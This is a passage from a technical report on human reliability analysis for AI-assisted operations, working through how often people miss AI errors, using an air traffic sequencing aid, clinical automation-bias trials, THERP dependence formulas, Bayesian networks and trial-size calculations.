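In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang break the functions into smaller steps. (DI&C is digital instrumentation and control.) Detection, understanding and action each include a step for verifying the result, and decision-making includes one for evaluating the decision. ISA has already gathered the data, interpreted them and chosen an order, so these checks are much of what remains for the controller. An analyst might therefore expect that when controllers miss an AI error, they usually do so during these checks, though that is a guess until someone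 records where controllers go wrong.

The interteam function covers only teams of people, so the analyst can't use it for an exchange between the controller and ISA, even if the designers call ISA a teammate. The analyst has to describe that exchange through other factors, such as the interface, the system's transparency and the reliability of the information.

For each function, the probability of failure is

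base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

Three of the 20 factors determine the base: the availability and reliability of information, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. Wrong advice can therefore raise the base. Each w is the weight for one of the other 17 factors, calculated as the error rate with an adverse condition divided by the rate without it. R allows for recovery and is normally 1.

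This formula adds the effects, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. With a base of 0.01 and weights of 3 and 5, it gives 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4), or 0.07. Multiplying would give 0.15.

Suppose the controller's detection, understanding, decision and action fail with probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001. Any one failure is enough for the task to fail, so

Pc = 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.079

To estimate Pt, suppose the time available averages 15 seconds with a standard deviation of 3, and the time required averages 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the spare time averages 5 seconds with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Pt is the chance that the spare time falls below zero, which is about 0.083. This makes P about 0.16.

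Now suppose ISA takes three of those seconds to recalculate, which leaves an average of 12 seconds. Pt rises to about 0.29, and the overall error probability P more than doubles to about 0.35, even though the controller's thinking is as reliable as before.

Analysts may set R above 1 only if the person has a real opportunity to correct the error. According to the NRC, this requires a way back to the failed step, a cue, someone responsible for noticing the cue, and enough time. The NRC gives no standard values for R and warns against using it routinely, because the error data already include the effect of people checking their own or each other's work. The lowest base values are for a crew with peer checking and supervision, so they may be too low for someone working alone with an AI. Analysts also should not treat the AI that gave the wrong advice as an independent check on the person who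 followed it. The next section covers this dependence.

NRC staff drew the method's base values and weights from a database of human error studies, which is an advantage over SPAR-H. The method still relies on judgement, since an analyst chooses which conditions apply. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the lasting limits of the field.

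### Keeping the methods as they are

Bye, who raised the question of traditional HRA with the nuclear risk community, argues in the same paper that the human's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers have implemented it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts can keep using them. A crew that checks a diagnosis from a language model has much the same job as a crew that checks one from conventional software. Bye accepts that digital systems and automation can create new failure modes, but doubts that AI adds any others.

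This is an argument from principle, without error data. The closest support comes from studies of earlier technology. Xing and Chang matched features of digital control rooms, such as scrolling alarm lists, to the failure modes and factors in IDHEAS-ECA. They then analysed two simplified events, based on real ones, in which staff used on-screen controls for simple actions. People using a screen lose some of the feedback they would see and feel with a physical knob, colleagues find it harder to check their work, and the system may respond before anyone can correct a slip.

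IDHEAS-ECA had a category for each of these problems, but the two cases contained too little context for Xing and Chang to rate many of the factors. Their work supports the claim that the categories fit digital equipment. Because they did not measure error rates, it does not show that the method's probabilities are accurate for that equipment.

Jafarli and Al-Douri applied Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic system, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor was giving it false data. MCAS was not AI, but the pilots had to deal with a machine that was acting on incorrect information, as a controller must when ISA gets a landing time wrong.

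The analysis follows five tasks from the emergency checklist: holding the control column, disengaging the autopilot, disengaging the autothrottle, cutting power to the electric trim, and trimming by hand. Jafarli and Al-Douri identified 13 actual or potential failures of seven types. Nine of the 13 were in carrying out actions. In their calculation, high stress and poor attention raised the probability of mishandling the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Trimming by hand had the highest error probability.

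Jafarli and Al-Douri find it reasonable that the lowest probabilities belong to tasks the crew completed. This is weak confirmation, because the analysts knew the outcome when they chose the conditions, and one success is consistent with a failure probability of either 1% or 30%. The case shows that an analyst can describe a crew's struggle with a malfunctioning machine in human-centred terms. But the analysis leaves out how often the machine malfunctions, and Jafarli and Al-Douri conclude that researchers still have to define failure modes for AI systems.

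### New values for new tasks

Skogstad and colleagues agree that analysts can at least partly fit AI into existing methods. Analysts could include it under the factors for interface, complexity or training. If people come to treat an AI system more like a person than like software, the teamwork factor might also be suitable in methods that have one.

The estimated error probability depends on which category the analyst chooses. Suppose controllers can't tell when ISA is dealing with a situation it handles badly. In SPAR-H, an analyst could describe this as a poor interface (×10), low training (×10) or high complexity (×5). Starting from an error probability of 0.01, the first two give 0.1 and the third gives 0.05. An analyst who entered both low training and high complexity would get 0.5. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same problem under two factors like this unless each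 factor affects performance in its own right.

Whichever category the analyst chooses, its probability was set with other technology in mind. This is the main point Skogstad and colleagues add to Bye. A method can therefore classify a missed AI error correctly and still give it the wrong probability. The probability could be too low, because wrong advice can look exactly like right advice, whereas a broken gauge may freeze or disagree with the one beside it. It could also be too high, because an AI that gives its reasons may reveal its mistake to an expert.

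If analysts keep using conventional HRA, Skogstad and colleagues would ideally like new task types and context factors designed for AI. One such task type might be "check a recommendation that is almost always right". SPAR-H would treat this as ordinary diagnosis, with a base error probability of 0.01, and only trials could show whether that figure is close to correct.

Skogstad and colleagues are also concerned that, as an AI improves, people may check it less, lose skills and respond more slowly, until they are no longer really in control, even though nobody decided this should happen. A single probability cannot describe this gradual change, so they suggest considering dynamic HRA, which recalculates human performance as events unfold. A later section covers such models.

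Automation can also add work at a bad moment. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, gives the example of a last-minute runway change. The crew now has to reset several systems, whereas a skilled pilot could once have worked out the new approach faster and with less effort. An analyst who assumed that automation always reduces workload would adjust the probability of human error in the wrong direction.

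Skogstad and colleagues base their case on professional experience and interviews, so it identifies plausible problems but doesn't measure them. They also point out that the underlying question is not new, since analysts have long applied THERP to industries and technology that its 1983 handbook did not cover. This shows that analysts can work with borrowed values, but it is not evidence that the values were correct.

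### Shaping factors for the machine

Another proposal is to describe the machine with shaping factors too. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for fleets of driverless passenger cars. These cars operate only within defined limits, such as certain roads and weather. Remote operators in a control room help when a car reaches those limits or can't interpret what is in front of it.

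An operator might identify an object on the road or give the car a series of points to steer through. The operator depends entirely on what the car transmits, and the video may arrive late or in poor quality. Other cars may need help at the same time, and passengers may have requests.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues look for counterparts in the driving system to many of the shaping factors that a conventional analysis would apply only to the operator.

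| Factor for the operator | Counterpart in the driving system |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Alertness and fatigue | Resource availability, including the state of the sensors, memory and energy supply |
| Experience and knowledge | System maturity: the data it has been exposed to, its test results and the range of conditions it is certified for |
| Bias | Bias from training data, algorithms or sensors |
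| Risk tolerance | The safety margins and confidence thresholds that trigger a fallback |

The last row shows why it can help to consider both sides together, since a design setting in the car can change the operator's error probability. Suppose one car requests help whenever its confidence falls below 99%, and another only below 90%. The first car sends more requests, so its operator is busier and may check each one less carefully. The second car leaves its operator more time but handles more doubtful cases alone.

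A single condition can also affect both. Suppose that in dry weather the car misjudges a hazard once in 1,000 encounters and the operator misses one in ten of these errors. In heavy rain, which blurs both the car's view and the operator's video, the figures are one in 100 and three in ten. If 10% of encounters happen in heavy rain, the joint failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00039

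An analyst who averaged each error rate over the weather before multiplying them would get 0.0019 × 0.12, or about 0.00023, which is roughly 40% too low. Describing the car and the operator under the same list of conditions makes this mistake easier to avoid.

The parallel has limits, some of which Correa-Jullian and colleagues recognise. They note that team cohesion and awareness of roles apply mainly to people. They also do not expect the cars in a fleet to differ from one another, whereas operators differ from each other and from day to day. A faulty software update could therefore affect every car at once, and an average error rate would not show this.

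Whether a machine needs shaping factors is also debatable. A developer can test the driving system in heavy rain and measure its errors directly, without treating a dirty sensor as the equivalent of human fatigue. The proposed factors would then serve mainly as a checklist of conditions to test. They have no base probabilities or multipliers, so they can't yet be used to calculate an error probability. Correa-Jullian and colleagues say validation remains a challenge because few projects collect data on remote supervision.

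Experience with human factors is a reason for caution about including factors such as "system maturity". Ronald Boring, a co-author of Skogstad's, notes that human reliability analysis (HRA) methods use anywhere from one factor to 50 or more, and that it is unclear how much the longer lists have improved the analysis. "System maturity" would be worth including if it predicted failures better than a measured error rate alone.

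### A trial that could separate the positions

No one has tested these three positions against a count of errors by people using AI advice. The simulator trial that Stroeve and colleagues proposed for ISA could test them. Before the trial, analysts would use an existing method to predict how often controllers miss wrong sequences from ISA. If the predicted miss rate is 0.1 and researchers insert 60 wrong sequences, controllers should miss about six. If they do, the existing values work for this task, as Bye's position would suggest. If they miss 30, the categories may still be useful, but the task needs new values, as Skogstad and colleagues would expect. A strong link between misses and some property of the AI, such as how confident it appears when it is wrong, would support adding a shaping factor for the machine.

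The analysts would have to commit to a rating of the display in advance. Depending on that rating, SPAR-H can give any of four error probabilities between 0.1 and 0.91 for the hurried controller, so an analyst who already knew the outcome could usually find a rating to match it.

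## Estimating AI errors that people fail to catch

An uncaught AI error is a wrong or missing AI output that the human does not detect and correct in time. The expected number of these errors in a year is

demands × P(AI wrong) × P(human misses the error | AI wrong)

A demand is an occasion when the AI should produce an output, even if it wrongly stays silent. The two probabilities, taken from the Alicante event tree, are P(W), the probability that the AI is wrong, and P(M | W), the probability that people miss the error. Developers can estimate the first by running the AI on recorded cases, but the second depends on people. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review for nuclear risk analysts, Stein (2026) argues that the second matters more and that the assessor should ask whether anyone will catch the AI's error rather than whether the AI will make one.

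### Why the unaided error rate does not fit

Many organisations have some idea how often their staff make mistakes without AI, but that rate will usually be too low an estimate of the last term. It is an average over all cases, most of them easy, whereas the last term covers only the cases the AI got wrong. Those are often hard for people too, since a blurred scan or an unusual wind can mislead both. People may also look for less evidence, or abandon a correct first impression, after seeing a plausible answer from the AI.

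Suppose a controller working alone misjudges 2% of 1,000 sequences. ISA gets ten of the same 1,000 wrong, and the controller alone would have misjudged four of those ten. After seeing ISA's answers, the controller accepts six of the ten wrong ones, so the last term is 0.6. Shared difficulty raised it from 0.02 to 0.4, and the advice raised it to 0.6. An assessor who used 0.02 would underestimate the number of uncaught errors by a factor of 30.

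### The 6% calculation

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends imperfect AI tools by multiplying the rates at which a person and an AI miss hazards when each works alone. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards, whose developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none had passed 70% on identifying hazards. Radpour replies that such a model could still help a researcher who overlooks things when tired or distracted. If the researcher finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, the chance that both miss a hazard is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the researcher is tired and finds only half, the chance is 15%.

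This is correct only if the AI is as good at finding the hazards the researcher misses as it is at finding the others. If the researcher misses 20 of 100 hazards and the AI finds 14 of those, six remain, as Radpour calculates. But if both tend to miss the same kind of hazard, such as static electricity, the AI might find only five of the 20, leaving 15. At worst, it finds none of them.

Automation bias can make the pair miss more than the 20% of hazards that the researcher misses alone, because the researcher may start to overlook hazards they would otherwise have found. The AI misses 30%, so the share that both miss is 0.3 × P(researcher misses | AI misses). If that probability is 0.2, both miss Radpour's 6%. If it is 0.6, both miss 18%, and above two-thirds the share exceeds 20%. The researcher must also act on the AI's correct warnings. Even with independent errors, if the researcher dismissed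 one in five warnings about hazards they had not noticed, another 2.8% of hazards would get through.

Radpour acknowledges that people may not act on the AI's warnings and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. Radpour expects little correlation when the AI only advises or audits, but does not measure it. Most of the trials below contradict this expectation, even though the AI in them only gives advice.

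### How often professionals follow wrong advice

Stein distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Most recent trials measure commission, and most come from medicine, where researchers can compare decisions with a known diagnosis.

Many published rates have the wrong denominator for P(M | W). According to Stein, clinicians in controlled studies changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a similar rate of about 7% (38 of 560 AI-supported assessments). But the 560 include assessments where the AI's advice was right. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of them, the rate when its advice was wrong was 38/140, or 27%. The 38 also exclude cases where an expert was wrong before seeing the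 AI's wrong answer and stayed wrong, which are uncaught errors too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. If the errors reduced accuracy only on the three altered cases, the physicians got about 38% of those cases wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the error rate among those who saw the wrong advice was probably higher.

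Testing whether people and AI struggle with the same cases requires errors made by a real AI system, because researchers choose which cases get planted errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies that recorded each clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer. Two used a real AI system, and the other five used a simulated one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing the answer of a language model that cites medical texts. The percentages below come from the published counts.

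| Task | AI | Wrong alone, all cases | Wrong alone, where the AI was wrong | Wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 41% | 67% | 71% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 27% | 43% | 51% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 17% | 27% | 37% |
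| Spinal X-rays | Real | 21% | 22% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 23% | 48% | 58% |
| Dermatology questions | Real | 29% | 48% | 66% |

In seven of the eight tasks, the last column is 10 to 38 percentage points higher than the unaided error rate. In the colorectal study, shared difficulty accounts for about 25 points of the rise and the AI's advice for about 10. In the dermatology study, each accounts for about 19 points. The X-ray study is the exception, but it contains only 64 decisions in which the AI was wrong. In ten of these, the clinician corrected their own wrong answer even though the AI agreed with it, perhaps because they looked again.

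In all eight tasks, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Stein recommends answering first for safety-significant findings because it preserves an independent judgement. The table suggests this does not remove the influence of the advice. At Alicante, the controller may see ISA's order before making their own judgement, so the miss rate could be even higher.

### What raises or lowers the rate

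Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In 48 decisions in the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Stein cites a large randomised study in 13 US states in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 points below their unaided level. With explanations added, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below that level.

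Experience generally helps people catch AI errors, but the size of the benefit varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was right, both groups scored about 80%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable with or without false AI findings. For inexperienced readers, false findings reduced the number from 19 to 7.

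Warnings can help people catch AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, in which three of six recommendations were wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In operations the light would nearly always be green, so people might stop looking at it. It would also stay green if the rating models made the same error as the model giving the advice.

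The lowest rate comes from lung pathology. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of these (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous AI answer. This rate is a minimum for P(M | W) because it excludes cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

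The result also depends on which decision the researchers count. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents often recognised the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still followed the AI when choosing how to manage the patient. The equivalent in a control tower would be a controller who knows the arrival should land first but still clears the departure. A trial should therefore record the clearance as well as the controller's opinion of the sequence.

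The errors people make when an AI gives no warning or advice are harder to study than those they make when its advice is wrong. One way to reduce wrong advice is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its answer when it is uncertain. A 2025 study of clinicians reports its main result in its title, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. An assessor who credits a tool for withholding uncertain answers should therefore also count the problems people miss when it does so. Adding a second person may not solve this. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

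It is uncertain how well these medical rates apply to a control room. Controllers have different training and can see the aircraft, which may help them notice a wrong sequence. But the AI erred in 2% to 50% of cases in these trials, compared with 0.1% in the Alicante example, and Stein warns that people who rarely see an error learn that checking is usually unnecessary. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment with a task closer to the tower's, in which 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close, some of them with a 90% reliable aid. The researchers' model of how people use the aid fitted the results closely, but applying it to an aid that errs once in 1,000 times would be a large extrapolation.

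Operators' predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence of how they will act. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not. The controllers' confidence that they could compensate for ISA's failures deserves the same caution.

For an operation with no trial of its own, the medical results support a starting range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for P(M | W). The next section covers how the assessor can narrow this range with local data.

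### Borrowing THERP's dependence levels

THERP offers another way to choose a value, using five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, in which k is the probability that the second task fails if the two tasks are independent.

| Dependence | P(second task fails, given that the first failed) | If k = 0.1 | If k = 0.001 |
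|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how much the choice of dependence level matters. At high dependence, a person who would independently miss one error in 1,000 misses half of all errors. Training that lowers k would hardly change this, so the designer would have to reduce the dependence.

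THERP's developers wrote these formulas for successive human actions, such as opening one valve and then another. Applying them to a person's check of an AI's output extends them beyond that purpose. The values lack a documented basis even for their original use. The 1983 handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park combine the five formulas into one:

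P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. Rearranging the formula gives a way to estimate a from data:

a = (m/w − k)/(1 − k)

where w is the number of trials in which the first task failed and m is the number in which both failed. Yang and Park tried this on student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from about 0.2 to 1, but each estimate came from only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs.

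The same formula works for AI advice if w counts the AI's errors and m counts the uncaught ones. In the dermatology study, the AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 61 of them. If k is the overall unaided error rate of 0.29, a is 0.52, which is close to THERP's high level. If k is the unaided error rate for those 92 decisions alone, 0.48, a falls to 0.35, because this k already includes the effect of cases being hard for both the AI and the physicians. An analyst should state which k the estimate uses, or a later user may count that shared difficulty twice. Across the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, using the overall unaided rate gives values of a from 0 for the X-rays to 0.52 for the ECGs.

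High dependence is therefore a reasonable cautious assumption for an untested adviser, and assuming zero dependence requires evidence. THERP's criteria support this because analysts choose the level of dependence by how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, and a controller typically checks ISA's advice about the same aircraft, in the same place, within seconds.

Under the dependence guidance for the NRC's newer method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the second, adjusts the relevant performance factors and recalculates the probability of the second failure. This method is also for human failures, but it adapts more naturally to AI because its factor for unreliable information can represent a wrong sequence.

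### A year of advisories

This invented case shows how much the level can matter. An AI gives an operations centre 100,000 advisories a year, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Staff reject one in 2,000 correct advisories. After either mistake, a later barrier fails one time in 100, and an accident follows. Without the AI, staff would make a dangerous error in one in 500 cases, which would lead to 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.01, or 2.0 accidents a year.

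With the AI, the expected number of accidents is

N × [p × m + (1 − p) × r] × b

where N is the number of advisories, p is the AI's error rate, m is the chance that staff miss an AI error, r is the chance that they reject right advice, and b is the chance that the barrier fails. The table assumes that staff would miss one AI error in ten if their check were independent.

| Dependence | Miss rate, m | Uncaught AI errors a year | Accidents a year | AI error rate at which the benefit vanishes |
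|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| Low | 0.145 | 14.5 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 23 | 0.73 | 0.66% |
| High | 0.55 | 55 | 1.05 | 0.27% |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 1.50 | 0.15% |

The AI reduces accidents at every level in this case, even if nobody ever catches its errors, because it is wrong half as often as the staff were. Dependence mainly affects the safety margin. If u is the unaided error rate, the benefit vanishes when

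p = (u − r)/(m − r)

If the check is independent, the AI's error rate could rise 15-fold, from 0.1% to 1.5%, before the centre would be better off without the AI. If dependence is high, the centre would reach that point after a less than threefold rise, which a change in traffic or a faulty update could plausibly cause.

An assessor who used the unaided error rate of 1 in 500 for m would calculate only 0.002 accidents a year from uncaught AI errors, instead of 0.1 or 0.55. The total would be about 0.5 accidents a year, nearly all from rejected good advice, so the AI's own errors would seem negligible.

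Rejected good advice deserves attention because it causes about 0.5 accidents a year at every level. Correct advisories outnumber wrong ones by 999 to one, so a small change in how often staff reject them has a large effect. A training course that made staff more suspicious and doubled the rejection rate to one in 1,000 would add another 0.5 accidents a year. To offset this increase, the course would have to cut the miss rate from 0.55 to 0.05.

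The clinical studies suggest a real risk that people will reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military cadets at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. The paper's explanation is that a strong AI gradually makes people less ready to correct it. But the counts are at least as strong evidence of stubbornness. In those four studies, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 169 times.

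The example also assumes that the later barrier works equally well after every kind of mistake. An uncaught AI error might leave less time to recover, as in the distraction scenario at Alicante. At high dependence, the AI would lose its benefit if the barrier failed after more than about one in 37 uncaught AI errors, instead of the assumed one in 100.

### What a Bayesian network adds

A dependence level describes how strongly two failures are linked, but not why. A Bayesian network can include the causes. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

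At Alicante, unusual wind might be one variable, with arrows to both ISA's error and the controller's failure to catch it. In this invented example, unusual wind affects 5% of arrivals.

| Wind | Share of arrivals | ISA wrong | Controller misses the error | Uncaught errors per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Unusual | 5% | 0.0105 | 0.5 | 0.00525 |

ISA's overall error rate is still one in 1,000. Weighting the last column by the share of arrivals gives 0.00031 uncaught errors per arrival. Multiplying the average rates would give 0.00012, which is too low because the weather alone makes the two failures dependent, as with the driverless car in heavy rain.

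An event tree could reach the same result with an extra branch for wind. But ten conditions with two states each would need 1,024 paths before the analyst even added ISA or the controller, whereas a network needs only the tables and arrows. The network also makes it easier to reason backward from an event to its cause. After an uncaught error, the probability that the wind was unusual is

(0.05 × 0.00525)/0.00031 ≈ 0.85

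The investigators would know to look at the wind data first. Staff can also enter what they know on the day into the network. When the wind is unusual, uncaught errors are 105 times as frequent as in normal wind, so tower staff might switch ISA off until the wind changes.

However, networks need a lot of input. If a variable has 15 two-state causes, those causes can combine in 32,768 ways, and no operation has data for all of them. Analysts therefore group the causes, use simplifying formulas or rely on expert judgement, and the result can depend heavily on these choices.

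### A network for a gas separator

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, applied such a network to human-AI collaboration in a process plant, using the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure rose too high. Wen's "AI" consists mainly of conventional control, alarm and shutdown systems. Wen excluded machine-learning controllers because they were still on trial in the process industries.

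Wen first used layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of independent safeguards. Wen assumed that a pressure deviation is always present. The failure probabilities are 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, 0.01 for the automatic safety system and 0.01 for the operator's manual shutdown of the plant. The probability that all four fail is therefore one in 10 million.

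The network then breaks these failures down into ten causes of AI failure, such as faulty sensors and lost communication, and 15 conditions that affect people, such as fatigue and poor training. The equipment figures come from an offshore reliability handbook and expert knowledge. The human error figures come from the database behind the NRC's IDHEAS method. Most inputs have a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.056 and 0.35 for time pressure and stress. Wen ran the network once with all the lower limits and once with all the upper ones.

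| Calculation | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Earlier fault tree, without people | 0.000815 |
| Four independent layers | 0.0000001 |
| Network, lower limits | 0.0000076 |
| Network, upper limits | 0.00011 |

The network's results are 76 to 1,100 times as high as the result with independent layers. Dependence could explain part of the difference, because the same operator may have to respond to the alarm and later shut the plant down by hand. If these two actions are highly dependent in THERP's sense, the probability of failing to shut the plant down rises from 0.01 to 0.505 and the product becomes about 0.000005, close to the network's lower result. THERP's formulas were written for this kind of sequence of human actions, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

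The network's accident probabilities are 7 to 107 times lower than the earlier fault tree's, and Wen concludes that people do much to compensate for AI failures. The network includes human actions and the fault tree doesn't, but the two also differ in structure and equipment data, so comparing them can't isolate the human contribution. Running the same network without the human actions would be a fairer test.

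Some of the network's tables are also hard to defend. In the one example Wen prints, the probability of an error is 0.021 with noise alone, 0.1 with heat alone, 1 with both, and 0 with neither. The additive formula in IDHEAS-ECA would not normally give two moderate conditions such an extreme effect.

Using limits instead of single values shows the uncertainty, which here gives a 14-fold range. It does not show which values in the range are more likely, and the two runs may not bound every outcome. The plant needs a manual shutdown less than half as often with the upper limits as with the lower ones, although none of the inputs has improved. An analyst should find out why before relying on the accident figures. Wen considers ranges this imprecise suitable only for comparing options, so they could help a plant choose between two alarm designs but could not show that either one meets an accident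 limit.

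## Collecting data on the team

The medical trials put P(M | W), the chance that people miss an AI error, between about 0.1 and 0.8. That range is too wide for most decisions, so the assessor needs data from the operation or a close imitation of it. The model's other inputs need data too, and no single source covers every input.

### Matching inputs to sources

For the Alicante tower, the sources could look like this.

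| Input | Main source | What to record | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | Usage logs | Every time ISA changed the order or should have | Logs omit the changes ISA failed to propose |
| P(W), a wrong sequence | Tests of a fixed version on recorded traffic | Wrong sequences by wind, traffic and aircraft type | Rare conditions |
| P(M \| W), a missed error | Human-in-the-loop simulation with planted errors | Clearances that follow a wrong sequence | Errors come more often than in real work |
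| Rejected good advice | The same simulation, then usage logs | Overrides of correct sequences | Someone must work out later which sequence was right |
| Response time | The same simulation | Seconds from the change to the corrected clearance | Controllers who never notice have no time to record |
| No timely go-around after a miss | Incident records and expert judgment | Late clearances and how each one ended | Very few cases |

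Incident reports alone can't provide a failure rate, because they count failures but not opportunities for failure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a study of self-driving cars that had this problem. The researchers judged that about 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, including 89 involving Waymo vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles. Only Waymo's mileage was available, so they could calculate a crash rate for Waymo (64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles) but not for Cruise.

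The National Academies committee recommends an incident repository for every AI system, where users and supervisors can record wrong or unexpected behaviour. It also suggests tracking how operators misuse or stop using a system. To use the incident reports in a risk model, the airport would have to store them with the usage logs, so that an analyst could divide the number of reports by the amount of use.

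### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose ISA's developers run it on recorded traffic and find no wrong sequences. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and more trials if any failure occurs.

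| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 | About 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

For very small samples, 3/n is a little too high, so the exact formula is better. Eight controllers tried ISA in the simulator. If each had met one wrong sequence and all eight had caught it, the result would have excluded only miss rates above about 31% (the exact bound).

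The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the real operation. Three thousand arrivals from one fortnight share the same weather, so they provide less information than 3,000 arrivals spread over a year. A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in rare conditions. If unusual wind affects 5% of arrivals, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them. With no errors in the sample, the developers could claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 overall, but only below 1 in 50 in unusual wind. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 in unusual wind, they would need about 3,000 arrivals in those conditions, which they could select from several years of records.

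Recorded traffic is easy to get, so running thousands of trials to estimate P(W) is realistic. Running that many for P(M | W) is much harder, because every trial takes a controller's time.

### A simulator study with planted errors

In a planted-error study, such as the one the ISA team proposed, researchers insert wrong advice at chosen moments and count how often people catch it. In a workable version, eight controllers might each handle 50 arrivals and receive five wrong sequences, for a total of 40 planted errors in 400 arrivals, or one in ten.

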